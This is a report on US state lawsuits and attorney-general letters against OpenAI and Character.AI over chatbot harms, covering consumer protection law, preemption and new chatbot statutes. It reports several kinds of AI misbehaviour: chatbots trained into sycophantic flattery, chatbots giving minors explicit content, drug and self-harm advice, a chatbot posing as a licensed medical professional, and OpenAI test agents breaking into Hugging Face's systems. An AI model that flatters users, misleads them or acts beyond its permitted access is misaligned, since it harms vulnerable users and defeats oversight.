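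On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025), including several from territories, sent the same 13 companies a second, much more detailed letter about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A sycophantic chatbot single-mindedly seeks users' approval, for example by flattering them or agreeing with their doubts and anger. The letter defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human. The phrase "likely to mislead" also appears in the FTC's test for deception. If a court accepted the parallel, a chatbot's own words could count as deceptive, whatever the company's advertising said.

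In the letter, the attorneys general partly blamed a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that score well. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so a model trained too heavily on their ratings can learn to flatter them without its developer intending it. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's May 2025 account of this problem, in which the company acknowledged risks to mental health and a risk of emotional over-reliance.

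They made 16 demands and asked companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. They wanted companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before release, publish the results, and recall products if dangerous outputs could not be stopped. They also asked for a permanent warning on the screen where the user types, named executives responsible for safety, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. Companies were to have outside auditors examine their models and let independent researchers publish findings without company approval. The demands also included logging incidents publicly, notifying users who had seen harmful outputs, and adapting conversations to a child's age.

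Much of this reads like a draft regulation, and the letter did not tie each demand to a statute. It said that failing to add safeguards "may violate our respective laws", citing duties to warn users, rules against defective products, children's privacy law, and bans on unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices. A company could refuse the demands without breaking any order, but the letter could still hurt it in court. Idaho must show that a seller knew or should have known what it was doing, and a company that had received a long letter describing the danger would struggle to claim ignorance.

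Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, four of the eight states that later sued OpenAI, signed both letters, and West Virginia helped lead the second, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Arizona and Nebraska signed only the August letter, Montana signed only the December letter, and Kansas signed neither.

### State suits against Character.AI

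Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 8 January 2026, eight days before the deadline in the December letter. It was the first chatbot harm suit filed by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman brought the case in Franklin Circuit Court and also named the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, as defendants.

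According to Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker*, Coleman alleged that the chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with minors and promoted drug and alcohol use while the company marketed the service as safe for them. In the complaint's words, the product "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends.'" This is partly an unfairness claim about design and partly a deception claim about marketing, and a more honest label would address only the deception claim.

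The state also used the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, a privacy law that had taken effect that month, to challenge the collection of children's data, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reported that the state asked the court to bar future deceptive and unfair practices in how the company creates, designs and promotes Character.AI. Legal Reader reported that the state sought penalties of at least $2,000 per violation.

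Character.AI replied that it had already stopped users under 18 in the United States from holding open-ended chats, which it said went much further than the law required. If so, Kentucky has less need for an injunction, but the company could still owe penalties for the period before the change.

Later in 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration sued Character AI, alleging that it violated the Medical Practice Act, which forbids posing as a licensed medical professional, according to the Commonwealth's *Shapiro administration sues Character AI over fake medical claim*. The company responded that it displays robust disclaimers telling users not to rely on its characters for professional advice, News From The States reported. A licensing law is narrower than a consumer protection act. Pennsylvania does not need to show that a chatbot's design is unfair if it can show that the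 chatbot claimed a license and that the company is responsible for the claim.

By May 2026 some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI faced the largest, a 42-state investigation led by New York. A joint investigation lets states share the work of questioning a company and reading its documents without committing any of them to sue.

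### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida filed its own suit against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County. Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against the company and its leader, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*. The state accuses the defendants of promoting ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

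The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, of which only the first four rest on the state's consumer protection act. The ninth count applies to every defendant except Altman, and the other nine apply to all defendants.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practice | OpenAI offers a dangerous product without adequate testing, age checks or warnings |
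| 2 | Unconscionable practice | Much the same conduct, on terms that users cannot negotiate |
| 3 | Deceptive practice | OpenAI misstated or concealed facts about safety, reliability and testing |
| 4 | Unfair practice based on COPPA | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without parents' consent |
| 5 | Negligence | The defendants did not take proper care in design, testing and warnings |
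| 6 | Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded a great danger |
| 7 | Design defect | ChatGPT is less safe than users expect, and safer designs were feasible |
| 8 | Failure to warn | Users had no adequate warning about self-harm, violence or addiction |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Consumers relied on false assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health and safety across Florida |

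Florida's act bans unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices. In its complaint, the state argues unfairness under both tests that come from FTC practice, the older one based on public policy and ethics and the narrower one based on injury. Applying the act to ChatGPT's free version is also less difficult than it might be in Iowa, because Florida's act covers supplying a service "by sale, rental, or otherwise". The state adds that users give data as well as money in exchange for the service.

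The unconscionability count looks weaker. Under the Florida case the complaint cites, one side must have lacked a meaningful choice, and the contract terms must unreasonably favor the other. Florida points to OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms for the first requirement. For the second, it argues that OpenAI misled users about safety and left out adequate safeguards, neither of which is a contract term. Idaho and Kansas let their courts consider a wider set of factors.

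Florida's fourth count treats a breach of COPPA, a federal privacy law, as an unfair practice under Florida law. It takes this route, and disclaims any federal claim, because states can enforce COPPA itself only in federal court. Florida must still show that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" that it was collecting data from children under 13. It infers this largely from widespread reports that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that knowing that children use ChatGPT does not mean knowing that a particular user is a child.

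### The statements Florida calls false

Florida's clearest target is an OpenAI post on LinkedIn that says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Parents could reasonably choose a product because of that sentence. OpenAI can point out that "helps keep" is a weaker claim than "keeps", and that it introduced parental controls in September 2025. Florida replies that a child can use ChatGPT without linking an account to a parent's, and that parents with linked accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations". The words "by default" are hard to defend if the protections depend on a step that families may never take.

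OpenAI also describes safety as "core to our mission", which is closer to puffery. Florida tries to disprove this claim with evidence of what the company did. Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the dangers of advanced AI, but according to the complaint the team received only 1% to 2%. The gap may show a broken promise, but it is less certain that it would have affected a consumer's decision to use ChatGPT, because the team worked on risks from future systems.

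Florida also challenges claims about what OpenAI's products can do. Its complaint cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida objects that the advertisements don't disclose ChatGPT's mistakes. A court may well treat the remark about experts as puffery. OpenAI's claim that its agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks is easier to test, but it matters less to the families at the center of the case.

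Florida's broadest theory is that ChatGPT itself deceives people by using the word "I" and emotional language, which falsely imply that it has human characteristics. If that were enough, almost every chatbot would be deceptive. Most adults know they are using software, so the argument is stronger for young children, and the complaint makes it mainly about them.

### The case against Altman

Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed, approved and benefited from the unlawful conduct. Its most relevant allegations concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, the company moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut safety testing from months to one week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida says five of the people whose cases it describes used this model, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died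 by suicide.

The complaint also covers Altman's earlier career, including disputed user numbers at his first start-up, and the OpenAI board's dismissal of him in November 2023, which the company reversed within days. It cites former colleagues who accused him of dishonesty. Altman has described himself in court as "an honest and trustworthy business person". The start-up's user numbers have no obvious connection with anything OpenAI told consumers in Florida, and a judge could exclude much of this material.

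Florida took most of the evidence in its complaint from journalism, especially an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, and from testimony in other cases. The complaint quotes few internal OpenAI documents, whereas New Mexico won its verdict against Meta largely with the company's own files. Florida can demand such files as the case proceeds, but when it filed, it had not shown that it had them.

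### How the other claims change the case

Six of Florida's ten counts require the state to prove elements that it would not have to prove under a consumer protection act. For negligence and product defects, Florida must show that OpenAI's conduct caused actual harm, and for fraud it must also show that someone relied on a false statement. The complaint describes a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, in which the gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns and crowds. OpenAI can answer the negligence count by arguing that the gunman's own decision caused the deaths, while the deception count lets Florida concentrate on what OpenAI told the public.

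The evidence of psychological harm has a similar problem. A four-week study from the MIT Media Lab found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. But the study did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. A Drexel University study found signs of addiction in teenagers' online posts about their reliance on companion chatbots, but those posts cannot show how common addiction is among ChatGPT's users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gathered more direct evidence by having researchers pose as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. These responses help show whether OpenAI's safety claims were true, even without proof that a real child followed the advice.

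Product liability adds a dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. Florida says it is one with a defective design, and that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features. The state must persuade a court to apply rules developed for physical goods to software that writes a new answer each time. The nuisance claim goes further by treating harm from many private conversations as an injury to the whole community.

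These claims could bring Florida damages as well as civil penalties, and they give the state another way to win if a judge finds that OpenAI's slogans were puffery. But they also give OpenAI more to contest, and they put the facts of individual deaths at the center of the trial. A suit based mainly on consumer law can focus more on what the company said and knew.

Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under its act, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida signed both 2025 letters, which gives it evidence that OpenAI had notice. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a judge found one violation per child, the maximum penalty for 20,000 children would be $200 million on that count alone. Florida also asks for damages, including treble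 and punitive damages, and for its legal and investigation costs.

Florida's most specific request is for an order requiring OpenAI to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting data from children under 13, and to let parents review what it had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) also singled out this request. Florida also asks the court to forbid misleading statements, failures to warn and the other practices in the complaint. It proposes no time limits or detailed testing rules like those in the Meta settlement or the December letter, so a judge who ruled for Florida would have to decide what changes would make ChatGPT safer.

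### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks with little or no human direction. Fifteen states, led by Iowa, sent a letter on 3 August.

The earlier letters and suits were mostly about what chatbots say to their users, but this incident raised the question of whether OpenAI could control systems it was still testing. Consumer protection law does not easily apply to such an event, because the target was a business and not a customer misled by an advertisement. The most likely link is OpenAI's public assurances about safety and testing, which Florida had already called false. California later sued over the incident. Iowa and seven other states filed their own suits against OpenAI ten weeks after the August letter.

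## Why the eight states did not wait for an AI law (2025 to October 2026)

When the eight states sued OpenAI, Congress had passed no law on how chatbots should treat children. Three of the eight had chatbot laws, but none would take effect before July 2027. The states' consumer protection acts were already in force and covered what OpenAI had done in earlier years.

### Congress, the White House and state AI laws

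In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters feared that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Forty attorneys general objected in a joint letter, and Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led a protest by 17 Republican governors. Two senators worked out a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some child safety laws, but it collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

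Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn, during talks on the annual defense bill. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it as Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025.

The executive order in the Federal Register (2025) requires the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard that would override state standards. The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make AI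 models alter truthful outputs. White House advisers must draft a bill to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy.

The order gives child safety laws little protection. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on "kids safety", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. But the only exemption for such laws is in section 8, which bars the advisers from proposing to preempt them in the draft bill. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* accused the administration of breaking its promise, and the order's wording supports this. The administration later asked Congress not to preempt state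 laws that protect children from harmful chatbot interactions, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). That request gave states some political reassurance but did not legally protect their laws.

Congress did pass one related law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It does not cover what a chatbot tells a teenager about suicide or how OpenAI advertises. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, but it had not become law a year later.

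### Why consumer protection acts are hard to preempt

An executive order by itself cannot preempt a state statute. The supremacy clause of the U.S. Constitution ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and a president's order is none of these. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has given them that power.

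The December order does not block any state AI law until a judge accepts the task force's arguments, an agency acts within its powers or Congress passes a bill. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described it as "blocking" a patchwork of state rules, but that is its aim, not yet its effect. The task force may argue, for example, that a state AI law unconstitutionally regulates commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs.

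If Congress preempts state AI laws, a general consumer protection act has a better chance of surviving than a chatbot statute. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's consumer protection act, alleging that a cigarette maker had falsely implied that its "light" cigarettes were less harmful. Federal law barred states from imposing their own requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let the suit go ahead, because the Maine act's duty not to deceive applied to sellers of any product. If a federal ban on state AI laws had similar wording, a state could make the same argument about advertisements for ChatGPT.

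However, Congress can displace general consumer protection acts if it words a statute broadly enough. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this wording stopped state attorneys general from using those acts against misleading fare advertisements.

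The 2025 moratorium would still have allowed some consumer protection suits over AI. The House version exempted generally applicable laws if they treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. The Senate compromise also exempted laws against unfair or deceptive practices if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. OpenAI could have cited that phrase to resist a consumer protection suit, but it would have had to persuade a judge that the burden was excessive.

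The executive order's instruction to the FTC is the part most likely to come up in such a suit. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving 15-year-olds accurate information about drug doses, OpenAI might object that the state was making it alter truthful outputs. The objection looks weak, because declining to answer a question does not deceive anyone, and an FTC policy statement does not bind a state judge. A state that asks only for honest advertising does not face this objection.

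### Chatbot and child safety laws in the eight states

State legislatures were much more active than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that hold humanlike conversations, usually over many sessions. It lists Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, but not the other five states that sued OpenAI. It also names none of those five among the states with laws on mental health chatbots.

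Arizona's legislature passed a chatbot bill that would have taken effect on 1 October 2027 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*), but the governor vetoed it in mid-2026 (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The table shows the laws in each state that could apply to ChatGPT. It leaves out the consumer protection acts and laws limited to social media or pornography sites.

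| State | Law | Takes effect | Enforcer | Covers earlier conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No chatbot law (HB 2311 vetoed) | – | – | – |
| Arkansas | No chatbot law | – | – | – |
| Idaho | Conversational AI Safety Act | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | No |
| Iowa | Senate File 2417, on conversational AI services | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | No |
| Kansas | No chatbot law | – | – | – |
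| Montana | No chatbot law, but a general consumer privacy act | 1 October 2024 | Attorney general | Not before October 2024 |
| Nebraska | Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | No |
| Nebraska | Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | 1 January 2026, with enforcement from 1 July 2026 | Attorney general | Not before 2026 |
| West Virginia | No chatbot law | – | – | – |

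The three chatbot acts contain no clause applying them to earlier conduct, and courts in all three states presume that new statutes apply only to later conduct. A state that waited until July 2027 could therefore have used its new law only against what OpenAI did from then on. To sue over ChatGPT's responses to children in 2025, an attorney general needed a law already in force that year.

The Nebraska, Iowa and Idaho acts share so much wording that they probably come from one template. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), a company must tell minors that they are talking to an AI, either with a permanent notice or at the start of each session and every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images for minors, claiming to be human or simulating emotional dependence on them. It also needs a protocol for responding to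 users who mention suicide. The Iowa Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* and the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) have nearly the same requirements. Iowa's act is the state's first law directly addressing AI, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026).

Even if these acts had been in force in October 2026, they would have supported a smaller case. All three states set civil penalties of $1,000 per violation (a minimum in Nebraska), capped at $500,000 per company, so at that rate a company reaches the cap after 500 violations. New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta, under an ordinary consumer protection act, was 750 times that cap. The chatbot acts also provide for actual damages, which could exceed the cap, but the state would have to prove what people lost.

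The acts also don't address false advertising, apart from claims to provide mental health care. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Most of the acts' protections for minors apply only when the company knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18. None of the three acts requires companies to check ages, although Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate them. A state that sues over a false safety claim doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew how old any particular user was.

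All three acts exempt voice assistants built into consumer devices and chat features inside other kinds of software. These exemptions could matter a great deal to companies that build AI into search, e-mail or phones. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026), published on a technology trade association's website, presented Nebraska's act as an example for other states. The industry's approval suggests that companies expect compliance to cost them little, though it does not mean the act is bad.

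OpenAI could use the new acts in its defense. It may ask why three legislatures passed laws against chatbots pretending to be a child's friend, with a year's notice and low penalties, if the older consumer protection acts already made this illegal. The states can answer that legislatures often add a specific rule to clarify an existing duty, and that nothing in the three acts limits the older ones. This answer works well for claims about false safety statements but less well for claims about the chatbot's design, because the legislatures considered the design problem in 2026 and chose a mild remedy.

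### Nebraska's design code

Nebraska is the clearest exception to the states' reliance on old statutes. Its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, accused OpenAI of violating the state's two consumer protection acts and the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The design code is a 2025 law on online services in general. It covers services that operate in Nebraska, have a user base that is more than 2% minors, and meet certain revenue or data thresholds, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Bill aimed at protecting youth online passed*. These services must protect the data of users they know to be minors and offer options to limit certain design features. CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025) described the code as unusual because it combines design rules with tools for parents.

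The code, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025), defines knowledge more broadly than the state's chatbot act does. A company's "actual knowledge" includes everything it has inferred about a user's age. If OpenAI's systems had estimated from a user's conversations that the user was 14, the company could not easily claim that it did not know.

But the code covers little of ChatGPT's history. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with enforcement from 1 July, according to Reed Smith's *Nebraska Joins the Kids Code Movement*. Thomas's *Nebraska Makes Last Minute Changes to Age Appropriate Online Design Code Act* explains that amendments widening it took effect on 17 July. Nebraska sued three months later. The state must rely on its older laws for anything that happened before 2026.

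### Laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws regulating the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, but these laws deal mainly with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot falls far outside that definition.

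New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WashU Law. It originally set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million and limited the act to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

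The three laws could have made OpenAI disclose more about its testing, which might have helped an attorney general prove that its safety claims were false. None of the eight states has such a law. Their complaints also raise the dangers of autonomous agents, and Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests them, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. A frontier law would suit the facts about agents much better than a consumer protection act written to stop dishonest selling.

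California also went further on chatbots in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to independent audits, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Two weeks after the eight suits, New York enacted a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features.

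### What the attorneys general said

Four of the attorneys general announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol on 14 October. Kris Kobach of Kansas gave the fullest reason for not waiting. He said that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 AI bills, that most had not even received a committee vote, and that many members did not seem willing to restrain AI companies. He called it "foolish" to wait for a national solution while more people came to harm (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

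The number of bills is weaker evidence than Kobach implied, because most bills fail in any Congress. His argument that suing is faster is only partly right. New Mexico's case against Meta took more than two years to go from complaint to verdict. At that pace, the suits against OpenAI would reach verdicts in early 2029, long after the chatbot acts in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska take effect, though a settlement or an early injunction could come much sooner. In Kansas, which has no chatbot law on the way, a lawsuit may still be the quickest option.

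Brenna Bird of Iowa explained why each state sued separately. She said Iowa's consumer protection law lets her act on behalf of all the Iowans a company has hurt, and that she filed in state court because it is a state law. She also said there was "power in numbers" against a company as large as OpenAI. Bird also had a moral reason for suing. She quoted Sam Altman, who had told *Politico* that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said the attorneys general refused to accept that.

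Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents to sit on a jury and decide how much harm OpenAI had done in the state. A jury will probably not decide everything, since judges normally rule on injunctions. JB McCuskey of West Virginia said that the states did not want to hold back AI, which he expected to cure cancer and help the military, but that it "can't hurt our children". Hilgers similarly said that the United States must win the AI race but that companies could not deceive customers along the way, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

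### Advantages they did not mention

Bird's explanation leaves out that the states could have brought their state claims together in federal court, as the joint case against Meta did by combining state claims with federal claims under COPPA. By relying on state law, the eight states made it harder for OpenAI to move the cases to federal court, where one judge could have handled them together. OpenAI must now defend itself before eight judges, any of whom could rule against it first. The states also take a risk, because OpenAI could win an early ruling and cite it in the other seven courts.

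An old statute also gives companies less opportunity to sue first. On 14 May 2026 NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked a federal court to block Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act, which was due to take effect on 1 July. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NetChoice argued that the act restricts protected speech and compared it to past attempts to protect minors from books, rock music and video games. Such challenges can succeed, as in March 2025, when a federal judge permanently blocked Arkansas's 2023 law requiring age checks on social media. A company can't easily ask a court to strike down a general ban on deception, because most of what the ban covers has no constitutional protection. OpenAI can still argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, but it will have to do so as a defendant, after the state has described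 the harm.

The executive order gave states another reason to prefer an old act. Its penalties apply to "State AI laws", and a consumer fraud act from 1965 is hard to describe as one, so a state that sues under such an act has probably not put its broadband money at risk. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (Kris Mayes of Arizona is a Democrat). A fraud suit also let the Republicans act against an AI company without openly defying a Republican president who opposes state AI regulation. None of them gave this as a reason, but the remarks about winning the AI race are consistent with it.

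Money may also have influenced the choice. On 29 April 2026 Bird's office asked Iowa's Executive Council for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office recommended a contingency fee, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026). A firm paid that way would have little reason to accept a case with penalties capped at $500,000. The eight states share counsel, according to Bernard and Hendrix, which also makes it cheaper to bring eight similar cases.

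Bird's office sent its request to the council three days before Iowa's chatbot act became law on 2 May 2026, so her office was already considering a suit under existing law when the state adopted the new one.

### OpenAI's answer and the absence of federal rules

OpenAI's spokesperson called for industry-wide policies, and there is a good argument for them. Levy reported that, according to the complaints, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so an order against OpenAI alone would leave more than half of the market as it is.

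But industry-wide rules would not settle whether OpenAI misled parents in the past. The consumer protection acts already apply to every company that sells to the public, so OpenAI's complaint is about which company the states chose to sue first. In March 2025, OpenAI also asked the White House to relieve AI developers of state regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. If Congress had accepted that proposal, the industry would have had a uniform policy, but one with few binding rules.

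OpenAI has a stronger point about the kind of rule a court can make, since a legislature can compare many companies' designs, while a judge sees evidence about only one company. But laws covering the whole industry can have low caps and broad exemptions, as the chatbot acts in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do. California's September law shows that a legislature can require much more.

Press reports often describe suits like these as a substitute for federal regulation. According to Levy, Congress is doing little, and states are using consumer protection laws to rein in chatbots. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* observed that American AI policy is increasingly made in the courts. This is broadly true and matches what Kobach said, but federal law also applies to AI companies. EPIC has argued that "No law has an AI exemption", and the FTC can use the federal ban on deceptive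 and unfair practices against these companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions.

A federal AI law might not have prevented the suits either. Federal agencies approved opioid drugs and licensed the companies that distributed them, but nearly every state still sued over opioids. Attorneys general often sue because they think federal regulators have failed, even where Congress has given those regulators plenty of power. A federal chatbot law would probably have prevented the eight states' suits only if it had also preempted their consumer protection acts, or if OpenAI had changed its product and advertising to comply.

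## The eight complaints of 14 October 2026

All eight states accuse OpenAI of much the same conduct. According to Newsroom America, they argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing users' delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. The argument about design is a claim of unfair or unconscionable practice. The states also allege deception, saying OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was.

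The lawyer Matthew Bergman called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken against an artificial intelligence company", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represents families suing OpenAI, so he has reason to welcome the states' help. The families must prove that ChatGPT caused a particular injury, but the states mostly do not.

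### Courts, defendants and lawyers

The table shows what each state filed and stressed. Carolino lists the statutes for Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska, and the West Virginia details come from the News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026).

| State | Attorney general | Court | Laws | Main points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Kris Mayes (Democrat) | State court | Consumer protection law | ChatGPT discourages teenagers from confiding in parents |
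| Arkansas | Tim Griffin (Republican) | State court | Consumer protection law | Misleading statements about safety |
| Idaho | Raúl Labrador (Republican) | State court | Consumer protection law | Harm to the public, including deaths and cyberattacks |
| Iowa | Brenna Bird (Republican) | Iowa District Court | Consumer Fraud Act | Missing warnings and restrictions, with a separate count on testing agents |
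| Kansas | Kris Kobach (Republican) | State court | Kansas Consumer Protection Act | Harm to children and deception of parents |
| Montana | Austin Knudsen (Republican) | State court | Consumer protection law | Misleading statements about safety |
| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers (Republican) | State court | Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | False impression that ChatGPT is a safe tool |
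| West Virginia | JB McCuskey (Republican) | Mason County Circuit Court | Consumer Credit and Protection Act and other state laws | Deceptive marketing, unsafe design, reckless release of ChatGPT and agents |

West Virginia sued OpenAI Global LLC and seven affiliated companies. Naming them all makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the state sued the wrong one, for example because one company runs ChatGPT and another published a statement about it. Florida also named Sam Altman personally. West Virginia sued only companies, so a trial there should have less to do with Altman's character and past.

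Two outside firms, the Pence Law Firm in Charleston and Kibler Fowler & Cave, represent West Virginia. Iowa's attorney general also asked to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave. In the request, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, wrote that the firm had experience of high-stakes consumer cases and that a procurement process was "not feasible under these unique circumstances". Critics of contingency fees object to hiring without such a process because nobody can tell whether another firm would have done the work for a smaller share of any recovery.

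The states' announcements also overlap. In its announcement, published by KVSH, Nebraska accuses OpenAI of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT is a "safe tool". West Virginia makes nearly the same accusation, that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT "puts safety first" (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*). If the complaints are as similar as the announcements, OpenAI can prepare much the same answer for all eight courts, but each judge will apply a different statute.

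### What OpenAI allegedly misrepresented

According to Fortune, the states say OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. Some of the best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The following month, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its other measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.

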